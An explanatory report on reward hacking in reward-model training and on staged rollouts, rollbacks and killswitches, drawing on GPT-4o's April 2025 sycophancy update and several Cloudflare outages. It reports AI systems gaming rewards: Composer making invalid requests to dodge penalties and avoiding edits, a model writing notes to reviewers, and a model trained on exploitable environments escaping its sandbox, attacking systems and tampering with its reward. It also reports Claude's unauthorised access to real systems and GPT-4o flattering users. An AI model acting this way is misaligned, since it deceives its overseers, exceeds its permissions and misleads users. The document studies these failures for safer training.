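Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to act as a mental-health counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward score rose throughout 200 training steps, but the model's rating on a separate test of counselling peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". When the researchers trained a model to write short stories, almost every story came to include the word "galactic". Neither word is a problem in a single answer, so a reviewer reading answers one at a time could easily miss the pattern.

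### Where quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model took the place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, trained language models against the smaller ones, and used the large one to measure true quality. For reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described above, the gain in true quality fitted the curve

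R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the distance between the system's current outputs and those it started with. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data, and a larger β means that over-optimisation sets in sooner. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

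A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the system unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its curve was R = d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β).

In the reinforcement learning runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the proportion is exact, the formula gives the gain for any length of training.

| Length of training compared with the peak | Gain compared with the peak |
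|---|---|
| Half as long | 85% |
| The same | 100% |
| 1.5 times as long | 89% |
| Twice as long | 61% |
| 2.7 times as long | none |

The reward score is still rising when developers pass the peak, so they can't use it to tell where the peak is. If they have to guess when to stop, they lose less by stopping at half the ideal length than by continuing to twice that length.

The curve comes from a simulation with older models and a reward model that didn't change during training. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons delayed the damage, and that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward model did little better than chance. But they didn't find a simple formula for the effect of more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes up that problem and aims to work out how far developers can safely train on a given set of preferences.

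### Retraining the reward model

One remedy is to collect new judgments on the system's latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the system again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this, also using a large reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

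The researchers got the best results when they pooled the judgments from every round and restarted the system each time from its original weights. When they continued from the previous round's weights instead, a badly over-optimised system often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. A developer may therefore have to discard some training as well as repair the reward model.

The systems in that simulation were tiny by current standards. Baldo and colleagues worked with a much larger model and got a less encouraging result. They listed the habits that their counselling model had exploited and built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred answer had none of those habits. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. The counselling rating again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. They retrained the reward model only once,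 so their result doesn't rule out the gradual improvement that Wolf and colleagues found.

Correcting the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent answers and could add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller model then checked every answer, and the answer lost half a point for each listed habit it showed. The final rating was 3.80 instead of 3.37.

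Each new penalty took effect with the next batch of answers, so this kind of repair had almost no rollout delay. It still had a detection delay, and the "Okay" habit spread just as it had before until a penalty explicitly covered it.

*CoRe* (2026) describes a similar approach for video generators, in which the reward model keeps learning from the generator's newest videos. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a system and its reward model can adapt to each other and settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see. Developers should probably expect to repair a reward many times, so it matters how long each repair takes.

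### The steps of a repair

A repair starts with finding the flaw, and user complaints usually describe only a symptom. OpenAI's search for the cause of the goblin habit, for example, took months. Investigators finally compared training answers that contained creature words such as "goblin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the "Nerdy" personality favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

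The developers then need new judgments that penalise the flaw. These can be quick to produce once the flaw is known. Baldo and colleagues made their 15,000 pairs from answers saved during training, without asking people to compare them. Judgments take much longer if they depend on later events, such as whether a user is still happy with some advice after a month.

Next, the developers retrain the reward model or change how the reward combines its signals. *IR³* (2026) describes several ways to do this once they know which features the system has exploited. They can remove those features from the reward, penalize them, or cap how much they contribute. With a cap, the penalty grows automatically when the system exceeds the limit and relaxes when it doesn't. They can also train the system on its existing answers that don't rely on the exploit.

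After that, the developers train the system again, evaluate it and roll it out. They have to judge the system trained with the new reward by some other measure, because testing the reward model alone isn't enough. In the counselling experiment, the original reward model agreed with 78.5% of the test judgments and the retrained one with 78.6%, so these scores were almost no help in predicting how either would hold up in training.

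The system may also have learned the flaw from sources other than the reward. OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, but still had to filter creature words out of its training data because it had trained later models on earlier models' answers.

Few of these steps have published durations. The fastest complete cycle is at Cursor, which makes a programming tool with its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes collecting users' reactions, adjusting the weights, testing the result and deploying it in about five hours, but each cycle makes only a small adjustment. OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-6 Luna after 22 days, but that figure doesn't separate work on the reward from everything else. None of these accounts gives separate times for collecting judgments, retraining the reward and evaluating the new system.

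### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update changed how the model used feedback and memory, added newer data, and introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

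Suppose a frank answer gets 6 from the main signal and 3 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering one gets 5 and 8. The frank answer wins on the main signal alone. But if the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the flattering answer wins by 5.6 to 5.4, and training makes flattery more common. The developers could correct this case by reducing the thumbs signal's weight to less than a sixth.

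The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update because the user trial went well. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting these results over the testers' judgment.

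A larger trial would probably have had the same result. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn them. If an operator judges a canary by nearly the same measure that the training rewarded, an over-optimised model will look like an improvement.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

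The first users to get the update therefore had it for more than three days before the prompt change, and for up to five days in total. If the rollback proceeded evenly, the average user waited only half a day for it, after the roughly three days OpenAI took to notice the fault and decide what to do. At those speeds, the earlier condition, c > D/(L+D), means that staging is worthwhile if it catches more than about 14% of such faults.

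Neither the new prompt nor the rollback repaired the reward. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was testing fixes and changing how it used feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Neither of its two posts gives a date for finishing this work. The rollback made the work less urgent because the older model was more balanced, but OpenAI couldn't safely train its next update with the same mix of signals. Long-term satisfaction is also slow to measure, so a reward based on it may take longer to test.

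The later goblin fault was much less serious, but a rollback would have been harder to justify because it would have meant giving up a whole new model, GPT-5.5, over a verbal habit.

### Whether a staged repair makes the drift worse

If a deployed model's weights are fixed, a staged repair doesn't widen the gap between what the reward model scores and what the developers want. GPT-4o's weights made it no more likely to flatter users on Sunday than on Friday. But each extra day exposed people to more bad answers, and some may have come to rely on them.

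The gap does widen if the model keeps training on the faulty reward. Cursor's Composer, which learns from its users, has had this problem. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to another program. Composer began making invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

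Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if they hadn't noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Suppose developers update a model every five hours and find a flaw in the reward after 20 updates, when the model's quality peaks. If they send a repaired model through the earlier 72-hour schedule while the main version keeps training on the old reward, the main version receives 14 more updates in that time. By Gao and colleagues' curve, it would lose about a fifth of its gain.

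Developers don't have to keep using the old reward during the rollout. Only the training system uses the reward, so they can replace it immediately, or stop training if they aren't sure the new one is better. The resulting models can still go through the rings. Staging therefore makes the drift worse only if training continues on the faulty reward during the rollout, which is usually avoidable.

A deployed model with fixed weights can still pass a fault on to its successors if developers train them on its answers. The longer the repair takes, the more bad examples developers then have to remove from the training data.

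Training on a faulty reward can also harm more than a model's style. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments that the company knew were exploitable. An environment is a set of tasks with its own scoring, which may come from a program instead of a reward model. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic deliberately concentrated the bad environments, so an ordinary training run should do less damage, but the result is still a strong reason not to continue a run after finding a serious flaw in its reward.

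### Less feedback from small rings

A small first ring exposes fewer users to a bad model but also provides less information for the next repair. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal from Composer's users as noisy, so each update needs a large batch of it. If the full user base provides enough in an hour, a ring with 10% of users would need ten hours, and one with 1% would need more than four days.

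The developers could also use feedback from people who still have the old version, but that feedback is about a different model's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such data is harder and makes over-optimisation more likely. Cursor avoids most of this problem by releasing quickly to users, but this leaves less time to find faults before they reach everyone.

Small rings are a particular handicap when a flaw is rare and still unknown. If it appears in one conversation in 10,000, a service with a million conversations a day produces 100 examples, but a 1% ring produces one. Once developers know what to look for, they can generate examples on their own servers, so the size of the ring matters much less. More feedback also doesn't help if it is the wrong kind, as with the many thumbs ratings OpenAI had for GPT-4o.

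### Stopping the training

Developers can also stop training until they have fixed the reward. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task hadn't mentioned one, and adding many disclaimers to score well on a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version that hadn't learned these habits. The over-optimised systems in Wolf and colleagues' simulation recovered badly, so going back was probably better than trying to train the habits away.

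By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, without stopping all training, and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

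The pauses that followed in the summer and autumn had more to do with security.

| What the company paused | When | Reason | What had to happen before it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July attack on Hugging Face | The attack, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
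| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic: higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | A new classifier to catch such behaviour, and manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Tests of the defences, repairs and tighter network restrictions |

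OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the restart of the large run. The September dates follow from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes the company.

These pauses are only indirect evidence about whether stopping helps repair a reward. Both companies had named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the trouble, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's plans included better reward models. But most of the published conditions for restarting concerned containment and monitoring. A company could meet them and still restart with a reward that favours bad behaviour, though it would be more likely to catch that behaviour.

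Both companies also restarted in stages. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one and ran smaller training jobs before the largest. Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk environments paused. Stopping everything and then restarting in stages prevents further drift while the developers gather evidence, and it mainly delays new models.

Pausing training doesn't protect people from a model that has already been trained. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around this time and that OpenAI was about to release Astra. It argues that this was reasonable because Fable 5.1 had probably finished training well before. That is fair if the checks before release can catch problems from the earlier training.

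Pausing can also delay repairs, because fixing a fault in the weights usually requires more training. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by moving its safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first.

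## Fast routes for urgent fixes and how they fail

The operator of a live service usually has to keep it running while a repair goes out, whereas developers can stop training while they repair a reward. An urgent repair needs a fast route, a release path that skips or shortens the usual stages. There are four common designs.

| Design | What it skips | What check remains | Who usually starts it |
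|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rollback | Most or all of the rings | The old version has already worked in real use | An automatic alarm, or the team that released the update |
| Killswitch | Building a new version, and all the rings | A written procedure | Engineers handling the incident |
| Compressed stages | Most of the bake time | Each ring still goes before the next | Someone with authority to raise the speed |
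| Emergency release | The release calendar, and sometimes a trial period | Automatic tests and a person's approval | A small group with special permissions |

Operators often combine these fast routes. They might use a killswitch in the first few minutes, roll back within the hour, and then send a forward fix through compressed stages.

### One release system with a speed limit

In *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Joyner, McCune and colleagues recommend building a release system that can work as fast as the operator might ever need, then adding limits that hold it to the current policy. An emergency release uses the same system "turned up to maximum", so engineers don't have to depend on a separate, rarely used emergency system that may not work when they need it.

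This design also lets engineers change speed during a rollout. Suppose a company finds a security hole in its own software and starts rolling out a patch on the earlier four-ring schedule. After 12 hours, it learns that attackers are using the hole. If engineers then release the patch to all remaining machines, the mean rollout delay is about 11 hours instead of 46.

The disadvantage is that a fault in the shared system can block both urgent and ordinary changes. At Cloudflare, for example, a failure stops one of the systems that send settings to servers, and Cloudflare notes that each halt also delays other changes.

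Some checks take so little time that even an emergency release can keep them. Joyner and colleagues give the example of a list of cancelled credentials, which an operator sends to all its servers after a theft. A bad list could cancel every valid credential and lock the operator out, so they suggest that each server refuse any list that would cancel its own credentials.

### Rolling back before investigating

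When a team at Google reasonably suspects that a new release is faulty, it rolls the release back first and looks for the cause afterwards (Hilton, 2017, *Reliable releases and rollbacks*). This saves time because the team doesn't have to prove that the release caused the problem before protecting users from it. Colleagues don't treat a rollback as criticism of the person who wrote the code.

For any bug that users can see, Hilton advises against writing a small patch and releasing that instead. A developer who is coding while a manager demands hourly updates is likely to make mistakes, and Google has often seen hasty fixes fail to solve the problem or make it worse. Even a fix that works may expose another bug, as one did at Anthropic in August 2025.

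Rollbacks can fail as well, so Hilton recommends that a team that hasn't needed one for a few weeks do one for practice. If the practice rollback fails, the team can return to the new version, which is working, and repair the rollback process without also having to deal with an outage.

A common reason rollbacks fail is that the data has changed since the old version last ran. If a release adds a column to a database and engineers then return to the previous version, that version has to work with a database structure it has never run with. Hilton's solution is to split the change into two releases. The first adds no features but can handle both forms of the database. Once it is in place, engineers upgrade the database, and only then release the version that uses the new column. This way, they have a safe version to return to at each step.

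This precaution makes some repairs slower. A repair that needs a new column takes two releases, so if each follows the earlier 72-hour schedule, the repair reaches the last ring after 144 hours. An operator in a hurry could speed up the preparatory release, since it isn't supposed to change anything users notice. But it still contains new code, so it shouldn't skip the first ring.

### Rollbacks that reopen a security hole

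Rolling back to an older version also reopens any security hole that the newer one closed. If the operator allows every rollback, an attacker who gains some control of the release system can reinstall a vulnerable version and exploit it. If the operator forbids rollbacks, a security patch that breaks the service has to stay in place until engineers build another version.

Joyner and colleagues describe several compromises. The simplest is a list of forbidden versions. It works well against accidents, but if the list always leaves one older version available, an attacker may be able to step back one version at a time to a vulnerable one.

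A stronger method gives each release a security number and sets the minimum number each machine will accept. Suppose version 7 has a security hole and version 8 patches it. Version 8 has a higher security number but leaves the minimum unchanged, so engineers can still return to version 7 if the patch is faulty. Once version 8 has proved stable, version 9 raises the minimum to version 8's number. Machines that install version 9 can then go back to version 8 but not to version 7.

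An attacker can therefore still exploit the hole until engineers trust the patch enough to raise the minimum. A long bake helps them find faults in the patch but also leaves the hole open for longer. Joyner and colleagues suggest that in an emergency, once enough machines have run the patch successfully, the operator could raise the minimum by a direct command instead of waiting for version 9. Those machines can then no longer roll back, so the command needs care.

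If a security patch breaks something, the operator has to compare the harm from the broken patch with the harm from the open hole. Sometimes the operator can remove the patch and disable the vulnerable feature. For example, if the hole is in a feature that converts uploaded pictures, the operator can return to the old version and turn off uploads until a better patch is ready.

### The killswitch of 5 December 2025

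Turning something off can be as risky as adding something new, as Cloudflare found on 5 December 2025. During a gradual firewall change for React, its engineers used a killswitch to turn off an internal testing tool, because they didn't need it just then and it had no effect on customers' traffic.

Most firewall rules block, log or skip a request, but the tool used one with the action "execute", which made the firewall run a second set of rules that weren't yet public. The killswitch correctly made servers skip the "execute" rule, but code that ran afterwards still tried to use the results of the second set, and failed. According to Cloudflare, that bug had been in the code for many years. Engineers had used the killswitch several times before, but never on a rule with this action.

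The affected customers were still on Cloudflare's older proxy software and used its standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and nearly every request to their sites returned an error. Cloudflare's newer proxy, written in Rust, didn't have the bug.

The same fast route delivered both the fault and the fix. The killswitch had reached the whole network by 08:48 UTC, a minute after engineers sent it out, and the reversal at 09:11 also took about a minute. Sending the reversal out in rings would have left many customers with broken sites for longer. But sending the killswitch to a few servers first would have done almost no harm, because only the engineers wanted the tool off, and they wanted it off for a change that was itself going out gradually. Because the fault broke nearly every request to an affected site, five minutes on a few servers with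 the older software would probably have revealed it.

Unlike a rollback, which restores a combination of code and settings that has already run, a killswitch leaves the current version running with one part disabled, a combination that may never have run before. The engineers followed the standard procedure, but it couldn't protect them from an untested combination. An operator could reduce this risk by practising each killswitch on a few servers, with every type of rule it might have to turn off. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* similarly recommends testing recovery mechanisms before an emergency.

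### Two other global outages

On 2 July 2019, a new firewall rule used up the processing capacity of Cloudflare's servers worldwide. Engineers meant the minor change for a log-only trial, but a log-only rule still has to run, and this one contained a search pattern that could take an enormous number of steps. The company's tests checked whether rules matched the right requests but not how much computing they used.

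*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains that Cloudflare released ordinary software in stages, first to its own employees, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test locations with both paying and non-paying customers. Firewall rules skipped these stages so the company could respond quickly to attacks. The rule that caused the outage went out at 13:42 UTC through Quicksilver, a system that typically reached every machine in under three seconds.

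The first alert came three minutes later. Engineers identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00 and proposed turning it off worldwide at 14:02. They couldn't do so until 14:07, because they normally logged in through Cloudflare's own products, which were down. Some had also lost access because a security feature disabled the credentials of people who seldom used the control panel. Traffic had recovered by 14:09.

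The killswitch was the better choice here because the planned rollback required building the firewall software twice and would have taken too long. Using the killswitch left everyone without the firewall until 14:52, although Cloudflare's other defences kept working. Before turning the firewall back on, engineers moved paying customers' traffic out of one city and tested their fix there.

On 18 November 2025, the fault was in a data file that Cloudflare used to detect bots, the automated programs that visit websites. Cloudflare made a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because the people who run harmful bots change their methods quickly. That morning, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries in the file. The servers normally needed about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed the file past their limit of 200, and the software that read it crashed.

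The permissions change was going out gradually, so at first only some parts of the database produced bad files. The network failed when it received a bad file and recovered when it received a good one, which helped convince engineers that they were under attack. The staged change was harder to diagnose because its results went straight into an unstaged system. Every machine received the same file at the same time, so there was no healthy group left for comparison.

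Cloudflare (2025) dates the first errors to 11:28. By 13:37, engineers were confident that the file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped new files and sent out an older one that worked, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again. Some services didn't recover until 17:06. A killswitch for the bot detector might have saved up to 53 minutes between finding the cause and restoring traffic, but it couldn't have shortened the two hours before the cause was found. After this outage, Cloudflare planned to add more global killswitches, though the one that caused trouble 17 days later already existed.

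### Cloudflare's reforms

In December 2025, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to roll out settings changes in stages, the same way as software. The company had concluded that near-instant deployment was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". It finished the work by May 2026.

Cloudflare's new internal system, Snapstone, bundles a settings change into a package and releases it gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Teams can add new kinds of data to it when they discover a risk. Cloudflare writes that "in most cases" its internal settings changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some may still do so.

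Servers now also keep the last good configuration where possible. If another unreadable bot file arrived, they would reject it and keep using the old one. If the old file weren't available either, they would let traffic through without up-to-date bot scores. A slightly outdated file might miss some new bots, but that is much better than taking websites offline. This safeguard takes almost no time, so it suits data that changes every few minutes better than a long bake does. But the operator needs an alarm for old files, or a server could use outdated protection for days unnoticed.

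The third reform concerned emergency access. In both 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security systems had kept staff from tools they needed, as they had in 2019. Only a handful of people could use its "break glass" procedures, which give certain staff extra permissions in a serious incident, and those procedures covered few tools. The company built backup ways to access 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026.

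Such access shouldn't depend on the service that has failed. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a settings change that made a whole fleet of machines crash repeatedly and cut some engineers off from internal systems. Some of those engineers moved to secure rooms with backup access. Joyner and colleagues warn that emergency credentials are also hard to manage. Credentials that expire quickly may run out during a long outage, but those that last for months give a thief longer to use them.

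The reform work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some of Cloudflare's customers own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare tells other networks to send it the traffic for those addresses. Staff removed blocks by hand when customers asked. Engineers wrote a program to automate this and make it safer, but a mistake in its database query selected every block instead of only those awaiting removal. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes the irony that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to the failure.

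The program began deleting at 17:56 UTC. It worked through the blocks gradually and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 when an engineer stopped it at 18:46. At that pace it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. The slow pace limited the damage, but the program had no health checks between steps, so a person had to notice the trouble.

Stopping the program didn't bring the addresses back. Some customers could restore their own through the dashboard, and engineers restored about 800 blocks at around 20:20. For roughly 300 others, the program had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products. To restore those, engineers had to send new settings to every machine, which took from 21:08 to 23:03. (Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, give a total of 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline adds up to an hour less.)

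Cloudflare planned to keep snapshots of this data so that engineers could return to a working copy almost instantly. It also planned an automatic brake on deletions that happen too fast or too widely. In an emergency, the brake could obstruct engineers who need to make a large change at once, so someone would need permission to override it.

### Urgent protection since the reforms

Cloudflare deliberately introduces ordinary firewall rules slowly. Its *Changelog for managed rulesets* describes a seven-day cycle in which new rules appear on a Monday or Tuesday, only log matches for the first week, and begin to act the following week. The company releases a rule outside this cycle if a new vulnerability makes it necessary.

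Cloudflare issued an emergency release on Wednesday 14 October 2026 because attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in popular web frameworks. The new rule was set to block from the start, according to Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026). In the next regular release, on Monday 19 October, it would not have started blocking until 26 October, 12 days later. The reforms had left the fast route for urgent protection in place. Cloudflare (2026) had also issued an emergency release on 15 May for flaws in the web server nginx, about two weeks after announcing that the reforms were complete.

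These entries give dates, so they show how much of the release schedule a rule bypassed but not how long it took to reach every server. A few minutes of staging would matter little if engineers had spent several hours writing the rule. The same delay would matter more for the bot file, which stays useful for about five minutes.

Skipping the log-only week makes a rule more likely to block legitimate visitors. A customer can turn off such a rule for their own site, but once they have changed its action, Cloudflare can no longer override it. If engineers correct the rule the next day, that customer stays unprotected until someone turns it back on.

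Customers also rely on their own fast route, changing their settings whenever they like. On 25 November 2026, some changes to customers' lists and blocking rules took effect slowly. APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare incident on Nov 25, 2026* (2026) records the first notice at 07:24 UTC and a return to normal at 08:16. Cloudflare didn't link the delay to the new staging in its notice. The next day, a small group of customers couldn't use the dashboard where they manage their settings, and Cloudflare announced a fix 36 minutes after it began investigating (Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday*). Websites and existing protection kept working, but a customer attacked during that time might not have been able to respond.

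The share of traffic affected is a better measure of whether the reforms have worked than the number of incidents, because staging is supposed to reduce how far each fault spreads. Incident counts can also conflict with the company's own account. In September 2026, IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) cited a tracker that had counted 76 outages in 30 days across 49 parts of Cloudflare's service, while the company said everything was operating normally.

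### Whether everything becomes urgent

One objection to fast routes is that people will use them for everything. Cloudflare's history partly supports this, since none of the three changes that broke its network needed to arrive within seconds. The 2019 rule was a minor change that the company's procedure allowed to go everywhere at once. The bot file of November 2025 was a routine update. In December the company was trying to protect customers from an urgent threat, but turning off the test tool wasn't urgent.

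In these cases, though, the fast route was the normal route for certain kinds of change, so engineers didn't have to exaggerate the urgency of their work to use it. After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare promised to stage firewall rules and keep instant release for active attacks. Six years later, bot data and killswitches were still released everywhere at once, so the promise about firewall rules evidently didn't protect the company from other kinds of change that used the same system.

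Google used to update the basic software on its data-centre machines once a month, with exceptions for urgent security patches. Joyner and colleagues report that the list of exceptions grew until the monthly schedule no longer made much sense. The list grew because a month was too long for many of the changes engineers needed to make, not because anyone had misused the exceptions. Google then updated each software package on its own schedule.

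Both histories suggest that the best protection against overuse of the fast route is an ordinary route that is fast enough for most work. Engineers have little reason to skip a normal rollout that takes 20 minutes, as at Azure Front Door, but will often have a good reason to skip one that takes a week. Operators should also label emergency releases and review them afterwards, as Cloudflare's public changelog makes possible for its firewall rules. If emergency releases make up a growing share of all releases, the ordinary route is probably too slow.

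Requiring extra approval is a good way to limit how often people use the fast route, but it is a poor substitute for trying the change on a few machines. An approver can judge whether a change is urgent enough to skip the rings, but usually can't tell from reading it how it will behave on real servers. In 2019 a colleague had approved the faulty rule, the automatic tests had passed, and the plan included a rollback.

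### How often urgent fixes fail

The failure rates of urgent and ordinary changes are hard to compare fairly, because engineers make urgent changes when a system is already in trouble, and some would fail even without the rush. Rollbacks should also be counted separately from forward fixes, because a version that has already worked is less likely to fail.

Hilton's account of hasty fixes at Google is the clearest testimony that rushing does harm, but it gives no rate. In the data from Beattie and colleagues, three of the 16 replacement patches (19%) were faulty, compared with 18% of the originals. The sample of replacements is far too small to show that rushing made no difference.

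A fix can also appear to work and then fail. In 2026 Cloudflare resolved a fault with some website security certificates on 3 June, and the same kind of fault returned on 5 June, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). The second repair took about ten hours after engineers identified the problem.

Major outages are much rarer than faulty fixes. Cloudflare handled 476 changes to its firewall rules in the 60 days before Graham-Cumming's report, or about 2,900 a year, and had gone six years without a global outage. So the chance that any one change would take down the network was probably well below 1 in 2,900. Even so, a brief first ring would have been worthwhile for a rule that nobody urgently needed.

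The earlier example shows how likely a fault must be before a first ring pays for itself with an urgent fix. A faulty update does $400 of harm to each machine, and running an update on 1% of machines for an hour reveals 80% of faults. A break-in also costs $400.

| Break-ins while machines wait | Cost of waiting, per machine per hour | One hour in the first ring is worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds |
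|---|---|---|
| 1 machine in 4,000 per hour | 10 cents | 0.03% |
| 1 machine in 400 per hour | $1 | 0.3% |
| 1 machine in 40 per hour | $10 | 3% |

If rushing a fix makes it more likely to be faulty, the first ring becomes more valuable. In the worst of these attacks, a carefully tested fix with a 0.5% chance of a fault should skip the hour in the first ring, but a hurried fix with a 5% chance should still go through it.

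The operator can also shorten the ring instead of skipping it. Suppose five minutes on 1% of machines would reveal half the faults. In the worst attack in the table, those five minutes would be worthwhile if the chance of a fault were above about 0.4%. Most hurried forward fixes are probably riskier than that, so even during such an attack they should usually run on a few machines first.
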